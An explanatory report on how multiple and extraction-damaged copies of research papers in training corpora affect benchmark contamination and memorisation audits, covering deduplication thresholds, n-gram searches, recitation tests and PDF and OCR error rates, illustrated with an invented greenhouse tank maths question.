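# How duplicated and damaged copies of research papers affect contamination and memorisation audits

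## Contamination, memorisation and how research papers enter training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which developers use to score language models. The scores are useful only if the model has not been trained on the questions. This is hard to guarantee because models learn from trillions of words of text, much of it from the web, where people also post benchmark questions. Contamination means that a model's training data contains benchmark questions or answers. Memorisation means that a model has retained particular training text, so that it reproduces the text or gives it unusually high probability. Researchers audit models and training data for both.

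Research papers are one source of contamination. A paper can enter a training corpus (the text a model learns from) several times, as LaTeX source, as a PDF, or inside someone else's dataset. The copies often differ because the programs that convert PDFs to plain text make mistakes. Most audit methods compare text with text, so they may miss a copy with enough mistakes while the model still learns from it. No published study seems to follow damaged copies of papers from text extraction through training to the audit. The available evidence comes from studies of separate stages, some using research papers and more using ordinary web text.

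### One paper's route into a training corpus

Imagine a benchmark of school mathematics with the following test question:

> A greenhouse technician fills an empty tank with nutrient solution at a constant twelve litres per minute. After nine minutes a fitting cracks, and the tank then leaks five litres per minute while the filling continues. The tank holds 234 litres. How many minutes after the technician opened the tap will the tank be full?

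The answer is 27. The tank gains 12 litres a minute for nine minutes, which makes 108, and then 7 litres a minute for 18 minutes, which makes the remaining 126. The question is exactly 60 words long. A research group tests some models on this benchmark, writes a paper about the results, and prints the tank question as a sample in an appendix table, with the answer in the next column. The group then uploads the paper to arXiv, a public preprint server.

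Some developers collect papers by bulk download. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's account of an open model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes taking raw LaTeX files from arXiv's official storage and converting them with a program called Pandoc. Others crawl, which means that a program follows links from site to site and saves what it finds. For *Olmo 3* (2025), another open model, the Allen Institute for AI pointed a crawler at academic sites and paper repositories and collected 238 million PDFs. Fewer than half of them survived the next steps:

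| Step | PDFs left |
|---|---|
| Crawl | 238 million |
| Language and spam filters, text extraction | 160 million |
| Removal of near-copies | 156 million |
| Removal of documents with sensitive personal data | 148 million |
| Quality filters | 108 million |

The tank question's position in the paper makes it vulnerable to damage when the PDF is converted to plain text. *SciLaD* (2025), which describes a large dataset of scientific papers, reports that the quality of extracted equations and tables depended heavily on how the author had produced the PDF. Using the LaTeX source can also lose content. The K2 Team removed figures and reference lists from arXiv papers, so a sample question inside a figure would be lost, while one in a table should survive.

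The next step is deduplication, the removal of repeated documents or passages. An exact duplicate matches the original character for character, or token for token, over the stretch being compared. A fuzzy duplicate has some words or tokens replaced, inserted, missing or out of order. The Olmo team looked for fuzzy duplicates among its PDFs with MinHash, a hashing method that finds heavily overlapping documents without comparing every pair, and set it to catch pairs at least 75% alike. This removed only 2.3% of the PDFs. But *Olmo 3* also lists arXiv papers in LaTeX form as a separate source, taken from an older dataset that stops in April 2023. A paper from before that date can therefore be in the corpus twice, unless some later step removes one copy. The K2 Team pooled its curated sources and web crawl before looking for near-copies, and preferred the curated version when a document from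 each matched.

The quality filters for *Olmo 3* dropped documents that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. They could well have removed entire papers that report many results, including their appendices.

After deduplication, developers choose how often to draw on each part of the remaining pool. This can restore some of the repetition that deduplication removed, because a model may train several times on a document that appears only once in the pool. The arXiv portion of the Olmo pool holds 21.4 billion tokens but supplies 50.8 billion to the final mix, so the model trains on that text about 2.4 times on average. The K2 Team decided how often to repeat a document partly by how many duplicates it originally had.

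Decontamination means removing benchmark material from the training data or dropping the affected items from the test. The Olmo team's tool takes short runs of words from a training document at regular intervals and looks for them in the benchmark questions. When it finds a match, it checks the words on either side and deletes the document if the matching stretch is long enough. The team concentrated this effort on midtraining, a late phase of 100 billion tokens, and on the phase after it, which extends the length of text the model can handle. Most of the paper text is in the earlier pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens, where a copy of our tank question would probably not be removed.

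Finally, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, the units a model processes, each usually a word or part of a word. A misspelt word generally becomes a different sequence of tokens from the correct one, so two copies that look nearly alike to a person can differ more as training data.

### Why papers matter to benchmark audits

Papers about benchmarks tend to print samples, prompts and model answers, often at length and often in an appendix. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built an exact-string search engine over 46 terabytes of text and found an example in the Pile, a training corpus from 2020. A test question in OpenBookQA, a science benchmark, asks which of four animals a red-tailed hawk is most likely to swoop down on. An arXiv paper about OpenBookQA had printed the question as a completed sentence with the correct answer, the gecko.

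Xu and colleagues name four causes of contamination: blogs and papers that quote a benchmark item as an example, benchmarks built from questions already on the web, quizzes and datasets derived from a benchmark, and coincidence. They drew this list from a handful of worked cases, so it does not show what share of contamination comes from papers.

Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, distinguish text contamination, where the training data contains only the question, from text-label contamination, where it also contains the answer. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an early audit of the web corpus C4, had already made the same distinction. The hawk paper is an example of text-label contamination, the worse kind. The invented appendix is too, provided that extraction keeps the two columns of the table together.

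Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, defines contamination more broadly, to include paraphrases of a test item, later discussions of the benchmark, and the document from which the question was written. This last category matters for benchmarks built from papers. *RPC-Bench* (2026) tests whether models understand research papers, using questions that its developers derived from peer reviews and the authors' replies. The developers accept that models may already have been trained on the papers, but argue that recalling an isolated passage is seldom enough because the questions require evidence from several parts of a long document. They also rewrote the questions and reserved papers from 2024 for the test set. The rewriting seems useful, but the date split helps only with models whose training data ends before those papers appeared, and the Olmo crawl ran to December 2024.

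### What an auditor looks for, and where

A contamination audit checks whether test items were in the training data, while a memorisation audit checks what training text the model retains. The two audits could easily give different results for the same test item, because it may be in the training data and leave no trace that anybody can find in the model.

The method depends on what the auditor can access. If the auditor has the corpus, the obvious method is to search it, usually for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The 60-word tank question contains 60 − 13 + 1 = 48 runs of thirteen words, or 13-grams, and the auditor can look for each of them in the training text.

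Such searches both flag items that are not in the training data (false positives) and miss items that are (false negatives). In one false positive reported by Xu and colleagues, the commonsense question "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a line in a list of unrelated sentences. When they had a language model sort the flagged items, it classified about 3% of those from the Pile as false positives. Their search is exact and case-sensitive, and they warn that it may miss copies with small differences in the text. This is a concern for any text extracted from a PDF.

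Braun points out that the training corpus of most released models is not public, so the auditor has only the model. Cheng and colleagues call methods for this case gray-box if they use the probabilities the model gives to tokens and black-box if they use only its output. These methods include membership inference, which means judging from outputs or probabilities whether a given text was in the training data. Braun reviews the work on membership inference and finds that the usual methods do little better than guessing on pretraining data in fair comparisons, where the seen and unseen texts do not differ in topic or date.

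A completion test is more direct. The auditor prompts the model with the start of a passage and checks whether it produces the rest. Sceptics can object that the prompt gave away part of the passage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) addresses this objection by looking for test questions that were not in the prompt. The model receives a few solved examples and one test question, answers it, and then has to keep writing. The auditors check whether it writes out other questions from the test set. A match counts only if the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer all agree, ignoring capitals and spacing.

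Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA in this way. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9.1% and zero. One of the recited programming tasks kept a typing error from the original, "examble".

This is very strong evidence that the test items were in the training data, but much weaker evidence about how they got there. In the recitations that *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* displays, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote the questions in test-set order, which suggests a copy of the benchmark file, since a paper normally quotes only a few items. A search of public web text would not have settled the matter either, because finding no overlap is little evidence about a model unless the auditor has the corpus it was trained on. Xu and colleagues found no heavily overlapping HumanEval tasks in the Pile or in a large filtered web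 corpus, and only 0.61% in the worst of the newer crawls they report. A low score on the recitation test does not rule out contamination, since the model may have memorised text that this prompt fails to elicit.

### Memorising an item without gaining from it

Suppose the tank question was in the training data and the model remembers it. Its score need not be any higher for that. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, call the gain in test performance exploitation, and they measured it separately from memorisation. They trained BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in blanks, on Wikipedia text together with labelled examples from a benchmark. Half of the test items went into this training with their labels and half stayed out. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the task itself, meaning that they gave it further training on the benchmark's training examples.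 Their two measures are simple differences:

- mem = accuracy at filling in the correct label before fine-tuning, on seen items minus unseen items
- expl = accuracy on the task after fine-tuning, on seen items minus unseen items

With 200 copies of the benchmark data in a small corpus, mem reached 60% and expl almost 40%. With 100 copies in a corpus ten times larger, mem was 15% and expl under 1%, so the model had memorised some of the labels but barely used them to improve its score. When the test items came early in training, however, expl exceeded mem, so a weak result on a memorisation measure does not prove that contamination left the score unaffected.

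These models were small by present standards, but the gap also appears in later work. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on data in which they had planted test sequences, each repeated between 1 and 256 times. On three benchmarks, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on the planted items. But on WinoGrande, a set of ambiguous sentences with a blank to fill, models did worse on items planted as multiple-choice questions and then tested in fill-in form than on items they had never seen, and more copies lowered accuracy further.

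*Hubble* also supports the Olmo team's decision to decontaminate mainly the late phases of training. Text planted only in the first quarter of training was gone from the final model, and text planted only in the last quarter was memorised better than text spread throughout. This is better support than the team's own citation of Magar and Schwartz for the view that memorisation is strongest near the end, because Magar and Schwartz's BERT models had the highest memorisation scores when the test items came in the middle.

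The Olmo team came across the format problem by accident. Its tool found that all of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems much like the tank question, had leaked into the midtraining data, yet the model scored better on GSM8K after training on the cleaned data than on the contaminated data. The team accepts an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model, that the leaked copies were not in the test's format. A row in an appendix table is not in that format either, so a paper's copy of a question might raise the score less than a copy of the benchmark file would, though nobody has measured this for papers.

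Rewording a task, however, need not remove the benefit of training on its answer. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one. Singh trained add-on modules for two models, each module on the answers to half the tasks, so that every task had one module trained on its answer and one that was not. Each answer appeared in two forms, and each form was repeated 32 times. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from a base of about 25%, and by almost as much when Singh paraphrased the task. The conditions favoured memorisation, with heavy repetition in a final round of training and the same multiple-choice format in every test. Even so, the best model got only 36% of the tasks right after 64 exposures to each answer.

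Contaminated scores are hard to correct. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes marking every recited item as wrong, which lowers the average of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6. This assumes that the model could not have solved any of those items without memorising them, but it surely could have solved some. The 16.6-point drop is best read as the most that reciting these items could have added to the average.

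## Where copies of papers come from and how many there are

The paper with the tank question starts as one file, but more soon follow. The authors revise it on arXiv, a conference or journal publishes its own edition, a university archives another, and unrelated websites repost the PDF. Dataset builders convert some of these files to text, and other builders reuse the result. The copies differ in fairly predictable ways:

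| Copy | What usually changes | The tank question |
|---|---|---|
| Later arXiv version | Corrections, new passages and references, sometimes a new title or section order | Usually stays, but the authors may reword or move it |
| Published article | Title page, reference style, notation, copyediting, copyright notice | May move to a separate supplementary file |
| Author's or university's repository | Added cover page with a citation and licence notice | Same words |
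| Mirror or document-sharing site | Watermarks, repeated footers, added cover page | Same words, unless somebody scanned the paper from print |
| HTML rendering | Equations, footnotes and table layout; page headers disappear | Same words |
| Translation | Nearly every word; most numbers and formulas stay | Almost no run of words in common |
| Repackaged dataset | Title page, references and figures often disappear, and sometimes tables | Depends on whether the builder kept tables |

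Only the first two rows have large measurements of wording behind them. The rest describe common practice.

Klein, Farb and colleagues (2016) reported in *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-print Versions* that about 35% of the 1.1 million papers then on arXiv had more than one version. arXiv's bulk download service supplied only the latest version of each paper. Two datasets can still hold different versions of a paper if their builders collected papers in different years. For example, if authors revised a paper between the arXiv snapshot in *Olmo 3* and the later PDF crawl, both versions could be present.

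### How much publication changes the text

Klein and colleagues wanted to know what libraries get for their journal subscriptions. They started with the records of about a million arXiv papers, 44.5% of which listed a DOI, the permanent identifier of a published article. They obtained 12,202 of the published versions through their university's subscriptions. After splitting the files into sections, they could compare the arXiv and published versions of 10,900 titles and abstracts and 9,399 main texts.

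They scored each pair from 0 to 1 on five measures. The length ratio compares only length. The edit ratio starts from the edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other:

edit ratio = (combined length − edit distance) / combined length

Cosine similarity compares how often the two texts use each significant word. The Sørensen and Jaccard scores compare only which characters occur in each text. For the main texts, the scores fell as follows:

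| Measure | Pairs scoring 0.9 to 1.0 | Pairs scoring 0.8 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 80% | 14% |
| Sørensen | 74% | 25% |
| Length ratio | 66% | 23% |
| Edit ratio | 34% | 51% |
| Jaccard | 7% | 79% |

Klein and colleagues concluded that most published papers are largely indistinguishable from their preprints. That seems right for a reader who wants to know whether the content changed, but it is less reassuring for an auditor searching for identical runs of words. Cosine similarity ignores word order, and a text could keep all its characters while changing every sentence. The edit ratio is the most relevant measure here, but a score of 0.9 is lenient. Two texts of 40,000 characters each can score 0.9 with an edit distance of 8,000, because the ratio uses their combined length of 80,000. If those edits are all in one new section, every other passage still matches exactly,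 but if they are spread across the paper, they could break most of its 13-grams without changing the score.

Some of the difference between the preprints and the published versions comes from how the files were produced and converted rather than from editing. The researchers converted the preprints from PDF with a program called GROBID, while 96% of the published versions were already in XML, a structured text format. Some preprints also had long dashes where the published version had hyphens. So the authors and editors probably changed less than the scores suggest, although these differences still affect a program that compares the files.

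The researchers also repeated the comparison using the first arXiv version of each paper instead of the latest. The share of main texts with an edit ratio of at least 0.9 fell by 43%, from 34% to about 19%. The corresponding share for cosine similarity fell by only 2%. So much of the rewriting seems to happen between arXiv versions, before the publisher's copy appears.

The sample is narrow, since one journal, Physics Letters B, supplied 7,143 of the 12,202 published articles. The researchers did not compare reference lists because the formats varied too much. Klein, Farb and colleagues (2018) extended *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* with 1,443 full articles whose preprints were on bioRxiv, a biology server. They found more copyediting than in the arXiv sample, but still little change overall. Neither comparison is much evidence about machine-learning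 conference papers, which are more likely to print benchmark questions, and no newer study of this kind seems to cover them.

### Grouping copies by title and DOI

Dataset builders can group files that appear to belong to the same paper without comparing their texts. *S2ORC* (Lo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a corpus of 81.1 million English-language papers built this way from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. Semantic Scholar takes files from publishers, archives and the open web and groups them by similar titles and shared DOIs. For each group, Lo and colleagues choose one PDF, preferring open-access sources and then the file with the fullest publisher's record. A preprint and its conference version should therefore count as one paper.

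DOIs are often missing: only 64.3% of the papers in S2ORC have one. For the others the title has to suffice, and titles change too. About a tenth of the title pairs in Klein and colleagues' 2016 sample had an edit ratio below 0.8. A formula that Lo and colleagues use for a related task, matching entries in reference lists to papers, illustrates the problem. It splits each title into runs of three characters and computes

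S = 2JC / (J + C)

where J is the number of runs the titles share divided by the number that occur in either, and C is the number they share divided by the number in the shorter title. A match needs a score above 0.8. Suppose that our tank paper is called "Tanks and Taps" on arXiv and "Tanks and Taps: A Benchmark of School Mathematics" in print. The longer title contains the whole of the shorter one, so C is 1, but J is only about 0.27 and S comes to about 0.4. Whenever C is 1, J must exceed two thirds for a match. Semantic Scholar may group papers by a different rule, but any rule based on title similarity has to draw a line somewhere, and renamed papers can fall on the wrong side of it.

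Lo and colleagues checked 500 groups by hand. The title they had chosen for each group matched that group's chosen PDF in 93% of cases, and the authors matched in 89%. The check did not measure how many copies of a paper ended up in separate groups.

Even grouping copies correctly does not always leave one text per paper. S2ORC includes text from PDFs for 8.1 million papers and from LaTeX source for 1.5 million, and a paper can have both. The two versions would give different results for the tank question, because Lo and colleagues remove table contents from the PDF text but extract tables from the LaTeX.

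The way a corpus is distributed can also add copies. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, downloaded S2ORC in July 2026 to study which language models scientists use, and found the corpus halfway through a change of record format. The snapshot held 35.6 million records but only 21.3 million different papers, because about 14.3 million papers, or two thirds, appeared in both the old and the new format. These duplicates come from the format change and do not show how many copies exist on the web. They are easy to remove because both records carry the same identifier, and Dunivin kept only the richer record. A developer who loaded the whole snapshot without this step would have had two records for most of the papers.

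### Several copies in one training mixture

Training mixtures often combine sources that overlap. The mixture in *K2-V2* contains 11.1 billion words from arXiv's LaTeX files, 55.4 billion from S2ORC's full texts and 24 billion from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. It also includes 16 billion words of separate abstracts and 3.5 trillion words of general web text. S2ORC draws on arXiv and PubMed Central, so the same biomedical article could appear in the mixture as two full texts and two abstracts, plus any web copies.

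The K2 Team looked for near-copies across all these sources, but its method compares whole documents. S2ORC abstracts in the mixture average 166 words and full texts about 7,600. Even if a full paper contains its abstract word for word, the two share only about 2% of their text, which is below any ordinary similarity threshold. The tank question would not be duplicated this way, because it would not appear in an abstract.

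Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *YuLan*, combined arXiv LaTeX files up to March 2023 with peS2o, a cleaned dataset of about 40 million papers and abstracts derived from S2ORC. When they converted the arXiv files, they removed titles, authors, bibliographies and everything before the introduction. Copies of the same paper would then have been hard to match by title, unless the team had stored the titles elsewhere. The team did search for duplicates across datasets, but doesn't report how many it found among the papers. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), which describes a multilingual training corpus, lists S2ORC, arXiv and PubMed Central among the sources with "non-trivial" overlap, but doesn't give a number.

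### Measured overlap between collections of papers

Existing measurements vary widely depending on how closely two texts must match. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) looked for documents with exactly the same text in ten corpora by comparing hashes, short codes that almost certainly change if a single character does. S2ORC and peS2o had no documents in common, even though peS2o is a cleaned version of S2ORC. Neither shared any with the Pile or RedPajama, two training corpora that include arXiv papers. Elazar and colleagues attribute this to formatting differences, such as how each dataset lays out a paper's sections, so the lack of exact matches is not evidence that the corpora contain different papers.

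Tokpanov, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Zyda*, merged seven public datasets, including peS2o and a separate set of arXiv papers, and removed near-copies both within and between them. They identified near-copies by Jaccard similarity, this time dividing the number of 13-word sequences two documents share by the number that occur in either. They made one version of the corpus with a threshold of 80% and another with 40%.

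| Dataset | Billion tokens at the start | Left at the 80% threshold | Left at the 40% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 24.3 | 19.5 | 4.7 |
| peS2o | 57.2 | 56.3 | 53.4 |

When a paper was in both peS2o and the arXiv set, Tokpanov and colleagues kept the peS2o copy, which is why the arXiv set shrank so much more. Quality filters removed 11% of the arXiv documents, which explains part of the first drop. Lowering the deduplication threshold from 80% to 40% removed another 14.8 billion tokens, about three quarters of the arXiv text that was left at 80%. The filters cannot explain this second drop, because both versions went through the same ones. At the lower threshold, the team began to see pairs that were "the same paper but formatted in two different ways", and they traced a very large share of the arXiv duplicates to peS2o.

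A little arithmetic shows how two copies of one paper can score so low. A single changed word, if it is far from any other change, breaks 13 of the 13-grams that the copies would have shared and creates 13 new ones. With one such change in every 117 words, the copies share eight ninths of their 13-grams and the similarity falls to exactly 80%:

(1 − 13/117) / (1 + 13/117) = 0.8

With one in every 30 words it is about 40%. Changes at that rate would barely trouble a human reader.

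These figures are probably the best available estimate of overlap between two collections of papers, but they are not a count of shared papers. The team estimated that 5.4% of the matches at the lower threshold would be false. It also joined matching pairs into clusters and kept one document from each, so a paper could be removed because it resembled a second document that resembled the one kept. Both datasets also derive from S2ORC, so their overlap may be unusually high. The result still suggests that a developer who combines such datasets and uses a strict threshold will keep many papers twice.

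Overlap between PDFs and web pages looks much smaller. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which compares sources of training text in several languages, reports that the Arabic part of FinePDFs, a large collection of text from PDFs, shares negligible content with the other Arabic sources. Those sources are mostly web crawls, so this is weak evidence about research papers and no evidence about overlap between PDFs and arXiv's LaTeX files.

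There seems to be no published count of how many papers in a training corpus also appear there as mirrored or reuploaded copies from document-sharing sites, university repositories or unofficial archives. The closest figure comes from the Olmo team, which removed roughly 3.7 million files from its crawled PDFs as near-copies. That figure covers PDFs of every kind, does not separate reuploads from other near-copies, and leaves out any pair below the team's 75% threshold. Reuploaded papers could be a small part of those files, or the search could have missed many reuploads.

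## How text extraction damages papers

A PDF is a set of instructions for drawing character shapes at specific points on a page. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) note in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* that a PDF made on a computer records characters and their positions, but not which of them form a heading or a paragraph. The file doesn't have to list the characters in reading order, because their order doesn't affect how the page looks. An extraction program has to work out the words, lines, columns and paragraphs from the coordinates.

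The stored characters can also differ from the printed ones. *New Methods for Metadata Extraction from Scientific Literature* (2017) gives the example of a PDF with its own mapping between characters and printed shapes, where the page looks right but the extracted text does not match it. A scanned page is stored as an image, with no characters to extract unless someone has added a hidden text layer using optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads letters from images.

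### Nine faults in three patterns

Extraction faults differ in where they occur. Random faults damage scattered letters or words. Regular faults recur wherever the text has a particular feature, such as at every line end. Block faults remove or displace a whole passage but leave the surrounding text intact.

As with edits between versions of a paper, the pattern of damage determines how much unbroken text is left for a search to match. Suppose nine words in a 100-word passage are damaged. If they are evenly spaced, no undamaged run is longer than ten words. If they fall at random, the longest run averages between 25 and 30 words. If all nine are adjacent, one run has at least 46 words.

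Here is what each fault could do to the tank question, or to its worked solution in the case of the equation:

| Fault | Printed | Extracted | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved columns | A greenhouse technician fills an empty tank | A greenhouse technician We tested six models fills an empty tank on every question | Regular |
| Line-end hyphens | nutrient solution at a constant twelve litres | nutri- ent solution at a con- stant twelve litres | Regular |
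| Lost ligatures | leaks five litres per minute while the filling continues | leaks ve litres per minute while the lling continues | Regular |
| Line numbers | The tank holds 234 litres | The tank 415 holds 234 litres | Regular |
| Running header | How many minutes after the technician | How many minutes Tanks and Taps 14 after the technician | Regular |
| Garbled equation | 9 + 126/7 = 27, with a fraction bar | 9 + 126 7 = 27 | Block |
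| Flattened table | The question in one cell, 27 in the next | A greenhouse technician fills 27 an empty tank | Regular or block |
| Scanning error | The tank holds 234 litres | The tauk holds 284 litres | Random |
| Cut-off file | The tank holds 234 litres. How many minutes | The tank holds | Block |

When a program reads straight across a two-column page, it interleaves the columns. A question printed on the page keeps all its lines, but each is followed by a line from the neighbouring column. If the program drops a column or moves it elsewhere, a whole block of text is missing or out of place. *CASIMIR* (2024), which describes a corpus of scientific articles and their revisions, reports faults of this kind from the extraction program GROBID. GROBID removed parts of sentences, and it mistook some paragraphs for figures and moved them to the end of the document.

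A ligature is a single shape for two or more letters, such as the joined "fi" in many typefaces. The PDF may store it as one special character. The tank question has four words with this pair: fills, fitting, five and filling. If the extracted text keeps the special character, the word looks normal to a person, but a program comparing characters treats it as a different word. If the character is lost, "five" becomes "ve", and nobody can solve the problem without that number, which is the rate of the leak. *Lightweight and Production-Ready PDF Visual Element Parsing* (2026) describes the usual repairs, replacing ligatures with ordinary letters and rejoining words split at line ends. A crude version of the second repair would also turn "text-only" into "textonly" if the line broke at the hyphen.

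Line numbers are common in manuscripts under review. They are especially troublesome in mathematics questions, where a stray line number such as 415 looks like a quantity. Running headers also recur, but only once a page, so a short question contains at most one or two.

Text extraction damages equations because their meaning depends on vertical position. *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFS* (2026) lists formulas, Greek letters and superscripts among the items that PDFs often store in fragments or in a nonstandard form. Extraction can also scramble tables. A program that reads across the rows may put the answer, 27, in the middle of the tank question. A program that reads down the columns may list every question first and every answer much later, so the answer would still be in the training data but with little to connect it to the question.

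Scanning errors are harder to spot than the "tauk" in the table suggests. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a filter that used a word list to look for damage in Tamil text. It failed to separate damaged passages from clean ones because OCR often turns one real word into another. Errors in numbers are even harder to spot, since almost any string of digits is a valid number. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), which describes a corpus of Polish print from before 1919, gives the example of an encyclopedia's date of 1289 that came out as 1989.

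### Four routes from paper to text

Converting the LaTeX source avoids most of these faults, because line ends, columns and running headers do not exist until LaTeX typesets the paper. The converter still has to handle commands that the authors defined. The main limit is the availability of source files. Siebenschuh, Hippe and colleagues (2025), whose *AdaParse* system picks an extraction tool for each PDF, point out that most papers have no accessible LaTeX source.

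A second method is to read the text embedded in the PDF, which takes little compute. Siebenschuh and colleagues found that PyMuPDF, a popular tool that does this, was 135 times as fast as Nougat, a neural network that reads page images. Tools like PyMuPDF rarely misread a letter in a PDF made on a computer, but they are prone to all the layout faults. If the PDF is a scan with a poor text layer, they also copy the errors in that layer.

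OCR programs such as Tesseract ignore the embedded text and read the page image. Scans need OCR or a similar method, and they can make up a large part of a collection. Kumaresan and colleagues found that 5,006 of 8,053 PDFs from a Tamil digital library had only page images or an empty text layer. Those were mostly old books, so the share among recent research papers must be far lower.

The newest extraction method uses vision-language models, which take an image and generate text as a chatbot does. *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) describes one that the Allen Institute for AI trained with rewards for passing automatic tests on synthetic pages whose correct text was already known. It improved most over earlier versions on formulas, tables and multi-column pages.

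Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, combined two of these routes to build FinePDFs, which holds about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents. A classifier sent PDFs with usable embedded text to Docling, which detects the page layout, and sent scans to RolmOCR, a vision-language model. All PDFs that were cut off in the original crawl also went to RolmOCR, after Hugging Face tried to download them again. So a small PDF of the tank paper from arXiv might go through Docling, while a larger copy from a university repository, cut off in the crawl, went through RolmOCR.

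The results would differ even if both tools read every word correctly. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, counted formatting marks in training corpora, such as the symbols Markdown puts before headings and list items, and found them in 74% of the documents that olmOCR had converted for the Olmo pool.

Tools also differ in what they are meant to keep. Hugging Face removed repeated headers and footers from both streams. *LightOnOCR* (2026) rewarded another vision-language model for keeping headers, footers and page numbers, because the goal was to extract all the visible content. Under that goal, a running header in the middle of the tank question would count as correct output.

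### Measured error rates

In the most relevant test, Siebenschuh and colleagues ran six tools on 1,000 digitally created scientific PDFs and compared the output with text from the web versions of the same papers. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words match the reference text.

| Tool | Pages recovered | BLEU | Character accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
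| PyMuPDF | 91.3% | 51.9% | 67.0% |
| Tesseract | 91.3% | 48.8% | 67.8% |
| Nougat | 93.0% | 48.1% | 65.8% |
| Marker | 96.7% | 47.5% | 59.6% |
| pypdf | 92.0% | 43.6% | 32.3% |
| GROBID | 81.0% | 26.5% | 54.8% |

PyMuPDF's character accuracy was 67%, but it surely misread less than a third of the letters. Web pages and PDFs arrange captions, notes and equations differently, and a missing page or displaced paragraph lowers the score as much as many misread letters. The share of missing pages is easier to interpret and, for an appendix, more worrying. GROBID did worst, which matters because S2ORC used it to extract text from PDFs, although it used an older version.

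Nearly all tools do well on simple pages. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on passages of English web text rendered as clean single pages. Tesseract got 0.40% of the words wrong, olmOCR 2 got 0.42% wrong, and the worst system got 2.04% wrong. At an error rate of 0.4%, a tool would extract the tank question without a wrong word about four times in five. The contrast with the previous test suggests that most damage to modern papers comes from their layout rather than from misread letters.

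A benchmark called olmOCR-bench separates some of the faults. It has 7,010 pass-or-fail tests on 1,403 pages, which check, for example, that two passages come out in the right order or that a table cell is under its proper heading. *dots.ocr* (2025) lists scores for older tools, and Rangapur and colleagues list newer ones:

| Tests passed | Marker (2025) | olmOCR 0.1.75 (2025) | olmOCR 2 (2025) | Infinity-Parser2-Pro (2026) |
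|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas in arXiv papers | 76.0% | 74.9% | 82.9% | 88.1% |
| Tables | 57.6% | 71.0% | 84.3% | 91.2% |
| Multi-column pages | 72.9% | 78.3% | 84.3% | 83.7% |
| Headers and footers | 84.9% | 94.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Old scans | 27.8% | 42.2% | 48.3% | 58.2% |

Extraction of tables has improved a great deal. Extraction of multi-column pages has not improved since olmOCR 2, and still fails about one test in six. LightOnOCR-2-1B passes only 19.7% of the header tests, probably because a model passes them by leaving headers out.

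OCRia-1, the model that Rangapur and colleagues built, failed 440 of the arXiv formula tests, but in 143 of those cases it had written the right formula in a different LaTeX notation. These differences would not bother a reader, but a program comparing two copies of a paper would still count them as different text. The model's pass rate also rose by 2.4 percentage points when it received the pages at a higher resolution. Two dataset builders can therefore get different text from the same PDF with the same model if they use different resolutions.

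*Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025) rated how well tools recover the content of tables in arXiv papers, on a scale from 0 to 1. PyMuPDF scored 0.19, GROBID 0.31 and Docling 0.72. It is hard to tell where the FinePDFs dataset would fall on this scale, because Hugging Face used Docling's layout model to find the tables and PyMuPDF to read them.

Text extraction still works much worse on scans than on other pages, though the evidence comes from old documents rather than papers. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 configurations of OCR systems on 175 pages of microfilmed documents from Uruguay's dictatorship. On the median page, Tesseract got 11.9% of characters and 29.6% of words wrong, while the best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6, got 1.7% and 5.0% wrong. However, Qwen's average character error rate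 was 11.2% because it failed badly on a few pages.

Kocur's Polish sample had a character error rate of only 0.68% where the print was legible, but 45% of the sampled passages were too damaged to correct by hand. Even the low figure is significant. If the errors fell independently, the chance of at least one in a five-letter word would be

1 − (1 − 0.0068)⁵ ≈ 3.4%

or about one word in 30. As the previous section calculated, changes at that rate can bring the similarity of two copies down to about 40%.

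### Fluent text that is wrong

When a traditional OCR program misreads a word, it often produces an obvious non-word. A vision-language model has learned which words usually follow each other, so it may write a plausible word that is not on the page. Lee and colleagues tested for this by altering about 5% of the characters in their passages before rendering them, since a faithful system would copy the altered text exactly. In one version, they shuffled the inner letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd".

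olmOCR 2 got 4.8% of the shuffled words wrong. In 58.6% of those errors it restored the original word, which amounts to roughly 3% of all the shuffled words. Tesseract and Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, never restored the original. In a closer test, another model, Qwen3-VL-4B, restored 10% of shuffled six-letter words but none with eight or more letters.

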